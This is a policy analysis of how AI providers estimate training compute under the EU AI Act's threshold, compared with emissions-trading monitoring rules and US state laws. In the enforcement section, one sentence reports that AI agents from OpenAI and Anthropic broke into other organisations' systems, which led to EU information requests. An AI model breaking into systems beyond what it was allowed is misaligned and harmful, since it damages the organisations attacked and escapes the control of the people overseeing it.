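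The margin is a percentage of the reported figure, so an estimate can be further above the true figure than below it. For a model that took 10^25 FLOP, any estimate from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25 is within the 30% margin. The guidelines compare the provider's central estimate with the threshold and do not require the provider to err on the high side. A provider could therefore train a model with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, estimate 9.8 × 10^24 in good faith, and conclude that it did not need to notify.

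The Act's threshold has no margin, however. The model in this example would be subject to the systemic-risk duties once its compute passed 10^25 FLOP, whatever the provider had estimated, much as Nordzucker still owed allowances for emissions missing from its verified report. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model and may impose a fine. The guidelines do not explain how the Commission would treat an honest estimate that was within 30% of the actual compute but wrongly put the model below the threshold.

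A 30% margin on the total is also wide enough to hide the omission of a whole compute component. If the imaginary provider left out its private synthetic data, it would report 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the correct total of 1.05 × 10^25 would be only 24% higher. An official who had only an independent estimate of the total could not detect this mistake.

### When to estimate and what to file

Under Article 52 of the Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will reach it. Companies allocate chips well before training, so the European Commission expects a provider to estimate its cumulative compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the provider should notify without delay and within two weeks at most. Otherwise, it has to keep monitoring its actual and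 expected compute.

Suppose that in February the imaginary provider plans 6 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 2.5 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. Its estimate is 8.5 × 10^24, so it starts without notifying anyone. In June it decides to generate private synthetic data for a further round of training, at a cost of 2 × 10^24. It now knows that the total will reach 1.05 × 10^25, and the two weeks begin. (When a provider should ideally file is a separate design question.)

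The Commission treats any development by the same provider after release as part of the same model's life, so the compute used for it still counts. A provider that releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 2 × 10^24 improving it should therefore notify the Commission. But a provider could argue that compute used after release doesn't count, because Recital 111 refers to activities "prior to deployment".

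According to the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers file the notification through EU SEND, a secure document platform. The notification should give the compute in FLOP to two significant figures and describe how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. Two figures suggest more precision than the margin supports, since a provider that reports 2.3 × 10^25 may believe only that the true value lies between 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.0 × 10^25. The list of what the notification should contain doesn't include the uncertainty, which can stay in the provider's own records.

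The size of a compute estimate can matter even well above the threshold. A provider may argue in its notification that its model, despite exceeding the threshold, is not among the most advanced and so poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission will consider, among other things, how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A provider at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would presumably have an easier case than one at 10^26, so providers have another reason to prefer a low estimate. The Commission can reverse its decision if the provider's information turns out to be substantially incorrect.

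### Companies that modify someone else's model

In the European Commission's view, a company that trains a finished model further becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects this much extra training to change the model significantly. It chose a fraction rather than a fixed number of FLOP because training on the same additional data takes more compute in a larger model.

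If the original general-purpose model does not pose systemic risk, the new provider must meet obligations only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data. If the original model does pose systemic risk, the Act presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider takes on the full set of duties, including notification.

A modifier of the imaginary model would become a provider at a third of 1.05 × 10^25, or 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. But modifiers often don't know how much compute went into the original model. If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate the figure, the guidelines instead set the limit at a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. If the original model took 10^26 FLOP, a modifier that knew this could use up to 3.3 × 10^25 before becoming a provider, ten times as much as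 one that did not. The original provider's secrecy therefore lowers the limit for its customers, who have no say in it.

The rule also depends on a ratio of two uncertain numbers. If a company spends 3 × 10^24 FLOP modifying the hypothetical model, the ratio is 29%, just under a third. If each figure could be off by up to 30%, the true ratio could be from 15% to 53%.

The guidelines also do not add up modifications by different companies. If one company added 30% of the original compute and a second added another 30%, neither would become a provider. The MRR closes a similar gap for small source streams by applying its limits to their combined emissions. The gap in the guidelines matters little for now, since the Commission thinks that few modifications reach a third of the original compute.

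### The two systems compared

| Feature | EU ETS | AI Act and guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The authority approves the monitoring plan before the operator relies on it | None; the provider describes its method when it notifies |
| Accuracy levels | Up to four tiers for each input, with stricter tiers for larger sites | One margin, 30%, for all models |
| Confidence level | 95% | None stated |
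| Independent verification | An accredited verifier checks every annual report | None required for compute |
| Changing the method | Significant changes need approval | No restriction; the provider documents its method |

The last row leaves the most room for choosing a convenient figure. Suppose a provider calculates 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP from its chips and 8.5 × 10^24 from its architecture, which is about the average gap that Erben and colleagues found. The guidelines would let it use the lower figure and stay below the threshold without disclosing the higher one, as long as it sincerely considers the lower one accurate to within 30%. In emissions trading, the authority would decide which result counts.

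The guidelines are stricter than the MRR's tiers in one respect, because the 30% margin applies to the overall figure and not to a single input. To meet it, a provider has to consider the combined effect of utilisation, missing logs and every other source of error.

The AI rules most closely resemble the fall-back method in emissions trading, a rarely used exception. They permit at least four times as much error and do not require a yearly calculation of uncertainty.

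The looser rule is partly justified because a provider's compute figure mostly just determines whether a model is above or below a threshold. With a 30% margin, that is uncertain only for models with reported compute between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP. A provider that reports 10^26 could be wrong by a factor of five and still have the same duties.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, order providers to reduce risks or recall a model, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

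The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its author, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk. It also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their additional duties under Article 55.

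Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

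In October, Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, quotes her listing the subjects as security, external evaluation and monitoring. These are the same subjects as in August, so she may have been describing the same requests.

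Training compute doesn't appear in any of these accounts, which is unsurprising because the incidents concerned what models did, and frontier companies are unlikely to dispute that their models exceed 10^25 FLOP. A compute estimate would matter more in an inquiry into a smaller provider that hadn't notified, but no such case has become public. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

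*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applies to the break-ins at all. They disagree because the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that this leaves a gap around unreleased models. The notification duty uses the same definition. A company that plans to sell its model should notify before training, but one that trains a very large model and keeps it in the laboratory could argue that it has nothing to notify. The Commission narrows the gap by treating a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service for others.

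The Commission is also drafting rules on how long it has to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart a five-year limitation period, up to a total of ten years, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). A provider might have to defend a compute estimate long after the engineers who made it had left. The MRR requires operators to keep monitoring records for at least ten years, but the guidelines set no period for the records behind a compute estimate.

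### Compute in American rules

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU threshold. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Huxiu sees this as a step towards regulating the training process, although the main disclosure duties still depend on deployment.

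The California definition does not mention synthetic data. Suppose the imaginary provider made every part of its model ten times larger. Under the Commission's boundary the total would be 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, but without the compute for synthetic data it would be 8.5 × 10^25. The provider could reasonably conclude that SB 53 did not apply.

SB 53 is also more lenient than the EU toward companies that modify someone else's model. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, so a company that only fine-tunes would rarely qualify. The EU's one-third rule could apply to the same company at a few per cent of that threshold.

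California's statute prescribes no estimation method or error margin, and developers don't have to report their compute to the state. Each developer decides for itself whether it exceeds the compute threshold. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a figure accountants already check. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the statute's definitions every year and recommend any changes.

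Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As amended in 2026, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It also leaves the estimate to the developer.

The White House timetable of December 2026 names the companies it covers, so coverage does not depend on measuring compute. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had voluntarily committed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor of internal controls could in principle examine the logs behind a compute figure, but whether the standards will call for that is still open.

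## Whether required accuracy should rise with model scale

The EU ETS requires more accurate measurements from large emitters because a given percentage error costs more at a large site. At the reference price of €80 a tonne, a 1% error is worth €4 million a year at a plant that emits 5 million tonnes, and €40,000 at one that emits 50,000. Requiring more precise compute estimates for larger AI models would make sense only if the reasons for the emissions rule also held for compute, and under current AI laws most of them don't.

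### The reasons behind the emissions rule

The main reason not to require more accuracy for larger models is that errors have the most legal effect near the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A 1% error on a training run of 10^27 FLOP is 10^25 FLOP, as much compute as an entire model at the threshold. It has no legal effect, because the provider has the same duties at 9.9 × 10^26 FLOP as at 1.01 × 10^27. By contrast, if a model used 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and its provider reports 1.01 × 10^25, an error of 2% triggers all the systemic-risk duties. Distance above the threshold can matter when a provider argues that its model is not among the most advanced, but mainly for models slightly above it.

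Another reason is that the cost of measurement grows more slowly than the quantity measured, which probably holds for compute too. Software that logs training jobs costs about as much to write for 1,000 chips as for 100,000. The logs do grow, and Erben and colleagues think that records for each chip would become unwieldy at 100,000 chips, so they would accept averages for the whole cluster. They also cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP of training costs about $7 million. If careful accounting cost $100,000 (an assumed figure), it would add 1.4% to the cost of a run that size, and 0.014% to a run of 10^27 FLOP at the same price per operation. Large developers can afford better measurement, but regulators shouldn't require it if nobody uses the result.

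The EU also adds up the emissions of all sites and compares the total with a cap, and the largest sites account for most of the total. No AI law adds up the compute of different models.

Larger models may well be more dangerous on average and deserve closer attention, but that is a weak reason to require more accurate measurement of their compute. A regulator learns how dangerous a model is by testing it, and would learn almost nothing about the danger from knowing whether training used 9 × 10^26 or 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP.

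### How wide the undecided range is

Suppose a provider reports R, and the true value lies within a margin m of it, where m is a share of R. The report leaves a threshold T undecided if the threshold falls inside the range, which happens when:

T ÷ (1 + m) < R < T ÷ (1 − m)

For the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, this gives:

| Accuracy of the estimate | Reported values that leave the threshold undecided | Share of nearby models affected |
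|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 2 | 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 | 60% |
| ±30% | 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25 | 27% |
| ±15% | 8.7 × 10^24 to 1.18 × 10^25 | 13% |
| ±10% | 9.1 × 10^24 to 1.11 × 10^25 | 9% |
| ±5% | 9.5 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^25 | 4% |

The last column is illustrative and assumes that models are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^25. The first row roughly describes an outsider who compares the two estimation methods for a published model, since the methods usually agree within a factor of two.

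The same formula gives the precision a particular run needs. The margin can be up to T ÷ R − 1 for a run reported below the threshold and up to 1 − T ÷ R for one reported above it. For a run of 10^27 FLOP the limit is 99%, so the estimate could be almost a hundred times too high without changing the provider's duties. The limit is 233% for a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but only 25% for one of 8 × 10^24 and 17% for one of 1.2 × 10^25. The 8 × 10^24 run therefore needs a far better estimate than the 10^27 run, although it is 125 times smaller.

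In its guidelines, the European Commission already leans this way by asking providers whose first estimate falls below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute. But the same instruction and the same 30% margin apply to a provider at 10^24 FLOP and one at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Three tiers, assigned two ways

A regulator could borrow the idea of tiers from emissions trading without borrowing the way the EU assigns them. These three are an illustration, with each percentage applying to the model's total compute at the 95% confidence level:

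| Tier | Accuracy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±30% | Planned figures: chips, hours and expected utilisation |
| 2 | ±15% | Utilisation measured during the run |
| 3 | ±5% | Logs of every job, reconciled with the architecture-based estimate |

Under a scale rule, runs below 10^25 FLOP might use tier 1, runs from 10^25 to 10^26 tier 2, and larger ones tier 3. Under a distance rule, a provider would use the lowest tier that settles which side of the threshold its model is on. Four runs would fare as follows:

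| Reported compute (FLOP) | Tier by scale | Result | Tier by distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 | 1 | Below (at most 3.9 × 10^24) | 1 | Below |
| 8 × 10^24 | 1 | Undecided (5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25) | 2 | Below (at most 9.2 × 10^24) |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 2 | Above (at least 1.02 × 10^25) | 2 | Above |
| 10^27 | 3 | Above (at least 9.5 × 10^26) | 1 | Above (at least 7 × 10^26) |

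The scale rule requires the most work for the run that needs it least, and it leaves the one doubtful case unresolved. Moving the rule's boundaries, for example by requiring tier 2 from 7 × 10^24 FLOP, could resolve that case, but the rule would still require tier 3 at 10^27 FLOP, where it serves no purpose.

The provider applies the distance rule again after each new estimate, because a better estimate can move the figure as well as narrow the range. The provider that planned 8 × 10^24 FLOP might measure utilisation and find that the total is nearer 9 × 10^24. At ±15% the true value could then be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, so the provider has to go on to tier 3. If the job logs give 9.2 × 10^24, the true value is at most 9.7 × 10^24, and the model is below the threshold. Tiers 2 and 3 need data from the run itself, so a provider can't reach them before training starts.

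No accuracy tier can show whether a model reported at between 9.5 × 10^24 and 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP is above or below the 10^25 threshold, so the regulator needs a default for these models. Emissions practice leans towards overstating when data are poor, and an authority that followed it would treat them as above the threshold.

Tier 3 would be hard to reach for a model with several compute components. The provider of the imaginary model described earlier knew its total compute only to about ±12%. To reach ±5%, it would have to improve its estimate of the compute used for reinforcement learning from ±30% to about ±12%, and for synthetic data from ±50% to about ±15%. It would therefore need to log the model's attempts and the discarded text as they are produced.

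The distance rule has a fairness problem because it would put the heaviest burden on developers around 10^25 FLOP, who are often smaller firms, while the richest laboratories could use planned figures. But a provider that finds precise accounting too expensive can notify the Commission and accept the duties, after which a rough estimate is enough.

### When size is the right basis

The tradable permits that Christoph proposes would put a price on each FLOP, so the emissions cost test would work again. Suppose, for illustration, that permits for 10^25 FLOP cost $700,000, a tenth of the estimated training cost. Improving an estimate from ±15% to ±5% would then be worth $7 million for a run of 10^27 FLOP and $70,000 for a run of 10^25. If the better logs cost $200,000 per run, they would be worthwhile only for runs above about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator would be right to demand more accuracy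 from larger runs.

Christoph's permits would also carry risk weights. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and a developer with stronger ones would need fewer permits for the same compute. A weight of 2 doubles the value of an error, which halves the break-even size to about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the accuracy requirement should depend on the number of permits a developer owes rather than its raw compute. The weights would probably be much less certain than the FLOP. If evaluators could judge the right weight only to within ±30%, a compute estimate good to ±15% would leave the right number of permits uncertain by about 34%, and improving the estimate to ±5% would reduce that only to about 30%. Money would then be better spent on improving the evaluations than on measuring compute more accurately.

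In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue for a market that rewards efficiency. They argue that the industry's reliance on scale has pushed academics and smaller companies to the margins and increased energy use. A market can reward savings only if they can be measured. If it counted compute, a developer that used 10% less compute to train its next model could hardly prove it with an estimate accurate to ±30%.

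International agreements are a more complicated case. A limit on each model's compute requires precise measurement only near the limit, but inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody was training an undeclared model alongside the declared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes checks on whether a data centre's declared uses add up to the total estimated from instruments such as power meters. The accuracy these checks need rises with the size of the data centre. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100 chips perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP a year, so an inspector would have to account for all but 0.8% of it to rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP. For a cluster of 1,000 chips, accounting for a fifth of the year's compute would be enough.

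Nobody can measure the larger data centre that well from outside. The estimates from power draw and data traffic described earlier had a median error of 10.4% on older chips, which at this scale would be about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Baker and colleagues list modelling a cluster's utilisation and power use as an open research problem. Partly for such reasons, they would combine several largely independent kinds of evidence, including security features built into chips, devices that tap the network between them, and whistleblower programmes.

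Having several thresholds increases the need for precision, but not especially for large models. A model at 8 × 10^25 FLOP is far above the EU's threshold but only 20% below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, so its developer needs an estimate accurate to ±25% to tell whether the state laws apply. When thresholds are a factor of ten apart, a 30% margin of error leaves classification uncertain across about a quarter of the logarithmic scale. If they were less than a factor of 1.9 apart, every model between them would have an uncertain classification for at least one threshold. Required accuracy should therefore rise with model size only if the duties do. If crossing 10^26 cost a developer ten times as much as crossing 10^25, a wrong classification at the higher threshold would matter more, and a regulator could reasonably spend more to narrow the range of uncertainty there.

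The last case is a regulator that uses compute figures to decide when to move the threshold, a question now under debate in the EU. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were about to pass 10^25 FLOP, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. According to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice for AI providers had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would not keep the number of models above it small for long, since Epoch AI expects around 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

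Following the trend in training compute doesn't require high precision. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, so a 30% error in a model's compute corresponds to about two months of growth, and a threefold error to about eight months. Other uncertainties are much larger. When Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates up to August 2026, their intervals ran from 25 models to 2,007. A regulator following the trend would gain more from getting developers' own figures, all measured within the same boundary, than from tightening the permitted margin of error.

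The largest model does deserve the most careful measurement if the threshold is tied to it. One option that Erben and colleagues discuss would put the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. In mid-2026, Epoch AI listed that run as xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would make the threshold about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A 30% error in that estimate would move the threshold for every provider to either 3.5 × 10^25 or 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues also warn that leading laboratories could choose what to disclose to influence the threshold, so the regulator would need to check the figure they report.

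### Small components

However a regulator assigns tiers, it must decide which parts of the total a provider may estimate roughly. The EU ETS allows this for de minimis streams, and some compute components are small enough to deserve the same treatment. Erben and colleagues give the example of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, this step took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, against 4 × 10^25 for the original model's training. That is roughly 0.001%, too little to be worth measuring carefully. But the step raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2, which is one reason Erben and colleagues would let the authority ask for details of any technique, however little compute it uses.

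Their general cut-off is much higher, exempting techniques from detailed tracking if together they use less than 20% of the total. Averaging the two estimation methods leaves a difference of about 18%, which they round up to 20% because they consider anything smaller to be noise. They add that thresholds rise by factors of ten, so overestimating a run of 2 × 10^25 as 4 × 10^25 would matter little. But that run is already at twice the EU threshold, so no overestimate could change the outcome.

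Near the threshold, the cut-off could determine whether a model is recorded as exceeding it. If up to 20% of the true total goes untracked, a provider that counts 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 10^25. With the 30% margin as well, the true total could be 1.3 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.6 times the reported figure. A model just over the threshold could then appear in the provider's records at 6.2 × 10^24.

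A safer rule would make the provider estimate small components generously and add them to the total, as operators do for de minimis streams. The share of the total that may be estimated this way could depend on the run's distance from the threshold. For a run with 3 × 10^24 FLOP of tracked compute, a 20% allowance brings the total to 3.75 × 10^24, still clearly below the threshold. The run at 8 × 10^24 would need a much smaller allowance. At 2%, the share that the MRR allows at large sites, its total would be 8.2 × 10^24.

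A provider that uses the hardware-based method has an easier option. Its chip-hours already include the small components, so it can leave them in and keep detailed records only of the work it wants to subtract, such as crashed runs. This doesn't work for text bought from another company, because the chips that generated it don't appear in the provider's logs.

Two percent of 10^27 FLOP is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, worth $1.4 million at the permit price assumed above. A permit scheme would therefore also need an absolute ceiling on what counts as small, like the EU ETS's ceiling of 20,000 tonnes.

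### False precision about a disputed total

A sceptic could call a ±5% tier absurd when experts can't agree what to count. Including private synthetic data raises the hypothetical model's total from 8.5 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, a change far larger than the error any tier would allow. Erben and colleagues also caution that both methods only approximate the true number, which depends on driver settings, compilers and the chips' instruction sets. Even the industry's own conventions are too loose for tier 3, because the Frontier Model Forum accepts simplifications that together change the total by up to 5%, which would use up the whole margin.

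The objection is right that a regulator should settle the boundary before it asks anyone for ±5%. Until then, it should probably require nothing stricter than tier 2. While the dispute lasts, greater precision would still help the regulator distinguish disagreements about the boundary from measurement error. At ±30%, the ranges for the two versions of the imaginary model overlap by more than half, so an official often couldn't tell whether two providers had measured differently or counted different things. At ±5%, the ranges don't overlap, since one ends at 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the other starts at just under 10^25. If providers reported each component separately, the regulator could also recalculate the total whenever the boundary changed.

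The reporting format would have to change too. The European Commission asks for two significant figures, so reported values just above 10^25 FLOP rise in steps of 10%. A provider with a total of 1.04 × 10^25 would report 1.0 × 10^25, and the rounding alone would take up most of a ±5% margin.

### Reporting just below the threshold

Any threshold gives providers an incentive to report a figure just below it. If required accuracy rises with scale and a tier boundary sits at that threshold, the incentive is stronger, because the lower figure also qualifies for cheaper measurement.

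A distance rule has the opposite effect, because a figure just below the threshold triggers the most demanding tier. To avoid that tier, a provider at tier 1 would have to report less than 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. But if its model really used more than 10^25, that report would be off by more than 30% of the reported figure, which breaks the tier 1 rule. The provider can underreport within the margin, but not by enough to avoid the next tier. The same holds at tier 2, where the limit is 8.7 × 10^24. An honest provider over the threshold would avoid the next tier only if the true figure were above its stated range, which should happen in about one case in 40.

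The available checks for deliberate falsification are crude. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold gap between a provider's two estimates as evidence that it had broken the rules, and would investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Neither check would detect a provider that had cut its figure by 20%. Christoph suggests random audits with escalating penalties, and a regulator could concentrate them on reports between about 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, where a provider is most likely to benefit from a false figure.

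Providers can also avoid the threshold without misreporting, by training with less compute or by splitting the work. Christoph identifies workload splitting as a problem for permits. A developer might replace one run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP with two separate models of 6 × 10^24 each, both well below the undecided range. No accuracy rule can prevent this, since both figures would be correct. But if the developer later merged the two models, the European Commission would count the compute used for both.

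A stricter design would compare the threshold with the top of the provider's range instead of the middle. A provider would then have to notify from 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP at tier 1, from 8.7 × 10^24 at tier 2 and from 9.5 × 10^24 at tier 3. A tier 1 provider at 8 × 10^24 could either notify or get a better estimate, and reporting an imprecise figure wouldn't help it avoid notifying. The AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities only above 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission couldn't use guidelines alone to impose the systemic-risk duties at 8 × 10^24 on this basis. It could more easily ask such a provider for a better estimate.

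## Registering an estimation method before training

A provider near the threshold can give the Commission a better estimate only if it kept the right records, so it has to choose its method and set up its logs before training starts. How far in advance it does this depends on when it knows what it will train.

### When a provider knows enough to file

Erben and colleagues distinguish six "knowledge points", stages of development at which a provider learns more about its final compute. The table applies them to a hypothetical training run that starts on 15 February 2027. The provider rents 2,048 H100 chips for 180 days and expects 40% utilisation. It plans to spend 90 days pre-training a model of 105 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, followed by a short phase of reinforcement learning. The timings come from the study, and the estimates are illustrative.

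| Knowledge point | When | What the provider knows | Estimate (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | The chips it can get, a rough model size | Up to 12.6 |
| 2. Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | The design, a rough parameter count, the amount of data | 4.4 to 9.2 |
| 3. Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | A tested design, and its speed in small runs | 6.3 to 7.5 |
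| 4. Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | The final configuration and the chips assigned | 6.9 |
| 5. Start of training | Day 0 | The first measurements of actual use | 6.9 |
| 6. End of training | Usually 2 to 6 months later | The final compute | 10.4 or 9.6 |

The first estimate assumes that the provider uses every rented chip for the whole 180 days. The second allows for 80 to 120 billion parameters and 8 to 12 trillion tokens, and the third allows for utilisation of 36% to 44%. From the second row on, the estimates include 0.6 for reinforcement learning. The last row differs so much from the others because the provider changes its plans halfway through.

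Erben and colleagues recommend that providers notify the authorities at the fourth point, when they commit resources to pre-training. By then a provider has finished its scaling experiments and has a reliable estimate, but has not yet spent most of the money. The estimate is too uncertain in the first two stages. By the end of training it is perfectly accurate, but a regulator can no longer prevent anything. They also consider this fourth point the earliest practical moment at which a provider can be said to "know" that its model will pass the threshold, and the AI Act's duty to notify begins with that knowledge.

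The disadvantage is that regulators have little time to prepare. The table in the study gives them a few days to two weeks, although Erben and colleagues elsewhere give three to four weeks. A provider would also struggle to argue at this stage that its model poses no systemic risk, because the model does not exist yet. Erben and colleagues suggest that the provider could compare the planned design with existing models.

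An emissions operator has its method approved before it knows how much fuel it will burn that year. An AI provider could likewise describe its logs and formulas after the scaling experiments, then add the planned compute when it commits the chips. In the example, it would file the method on 18 January and the planned compute on 1 February. The authority would then have four weeks with the method, which takes the longest to read.

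A filing rule also needs a minimum run size. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would be too high, because training plans grow and the two estimation methods can differ by a factor of two. The example assumes that providers must file for any run they expect to exceed 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

### What a compute plan would contain

The European Commission lists the minimum contents of an emissions monitoring plan in Annex I of the MRR, and most of them have an obvious equivalent for compute. The next table adapts them to the imaginary run and compares them with the documentation that Erben and colleagues recommend.

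| Entry | Equivalent in an emissions plan | Imaginary run, version 1 | In Erben and colleagues' lists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Complete list of sources, with no double counting | All compute the Commission counts; model tests and failed experiments left out | No, they define it in a general rule |
| Compute components | Source streams, classed by size | Pre-training 6.3 (major), reinforcement learning 0.6 (minor) | Yes, as chips assigned to each phase |
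| Method and data source | Formula and source of each input | Pre-training: hardware formula, from job logs. Reinforcement learning: fixed allowance | Yes |
| Chips | Meters, with their range and exact location | 2,048 H100s in one named data centre, 16-bit numbers | Yes |
| Expected utilisation and evidence | Proof that each stream meets its tier | 40%, from test runs that reached 36% to 44% | Yes |
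| Uncertainty | Tier for each input | ±30% on the total, at 95% confidence | No |
| Controls on logs | Risk assessment and control procedures | Accounting staff approve any relabelling of a job | No |
| Responsible staff | Post in charge of each procedure | Head of training infrastructure | No |
| Version and possible additions | Version number and start date | Version 1, from 15 February 2027 | Partly, as shortest and longest planned duration |

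Erben and colleagues list the evidence to send with a notification and the documents to keep for verification. Together, the two lists also cover items an emissions plan doesn't need, such as a schedule with milestones, the expected rate of hardware failures, and which parameters are active for each token. Erben and colleagues cite two chapters of Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models as an example of the detail they want, though even that paper would fall short because it lacks full information on the training data and the training schedule. They add that the amount of paperwork should be proportionate to the risk.

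Controls on logs are probably the most important entry missing from their lists. Failed experiments don't count as training compute, so a provider can lower its total by changing a label. If an engineer marked ten days of the imaginary pre-training run as an abandoned branch, the total would drop by 0.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and chip and meter readings wouldn't reveal the change. The plan should therefore name someone outside the training team who must approve such changes, much as an emissions operator with no other control needs a second person to confirm its data.

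The rules for airlines are a better model for the last entry than those for power plants. An airline's monitoring plan must include its current aircraft types, the types it expects to add, and a procedure for choosing a monitoring method for each new type. An AI provider could do the same for training techniques. If the imaginary provider had listed a longer reinforcement learning phase as a possible addition, with a method for measuring it, it would have had the logs ready when it needed them.

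### A run that changes midway

The plan in the table treats reinforcement learning as a minor component with a fixed allowance of 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is reasonable for 9% of the total. On 12 April, two months into pre-training, the provider decides to expand reinforcement learning to 12 weeks on 4,096 chips. At an expected utilisation of 15%, it will take 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 41% of a new total of 1.07 × 10^25.

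Under Article 15 of the MRR, moving a source stream from minor to major is a significant change if it requires a different monitoring method. A different method is required here because an allowance is not an adequate way to measure two-fifths of the total. The provider files version 2, which calculates the compute used for reinforcement learning from chip-hours and regular measurements of utilisation. It can start using version 2 before the authority replies, since version 1 would count 0.6 however long the phase lasted. It must also notify the Commission under the AI Act by 26 April, because it now knows that the model will pass the threshold.

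Pre-training ends on 15 May, and logged utilisation was 38% instead of the expected 40%. This lowers the total to 1.04 × 10^25. Version 1 already provided for replacing expected utilisation with the measured figure, so the provider doesn't need a new version.

On 27 June, halfway through reinforcement learning, the provider proposes version 3. Its engineers have built a log of every token the model writes and learns from, and they want to count operations instead of chip-hours. The new method directly affects accuracy, so it is a significant change. Because version 2 still gives complete data, the provider has to run both methods until the authority decides.

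| Date (2027) | Event | Version used | Total (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 January | Provider files its method | 1 | None yet |
| 1 February | It commits chips and files its estimate | 1 | 6.9 |
| 12 April | It adds a large reinforcement learning phase | 2 | 10.7 |
| 26 April | Last day to notify the Commission | 2 | 11 (two significant figures) |
| 15 May | Pre-training ends | 2 | 10.4 |
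| 27 June | It proposes to count tokens | 2 and 3 | 10.4 |
| 7 August | Training ends | 2 and 3 | 10.4 or 9.6 |
| 30 August | The authority decides | 2 or 3 | 10.4 if it refuses, 9.6 if it approves |

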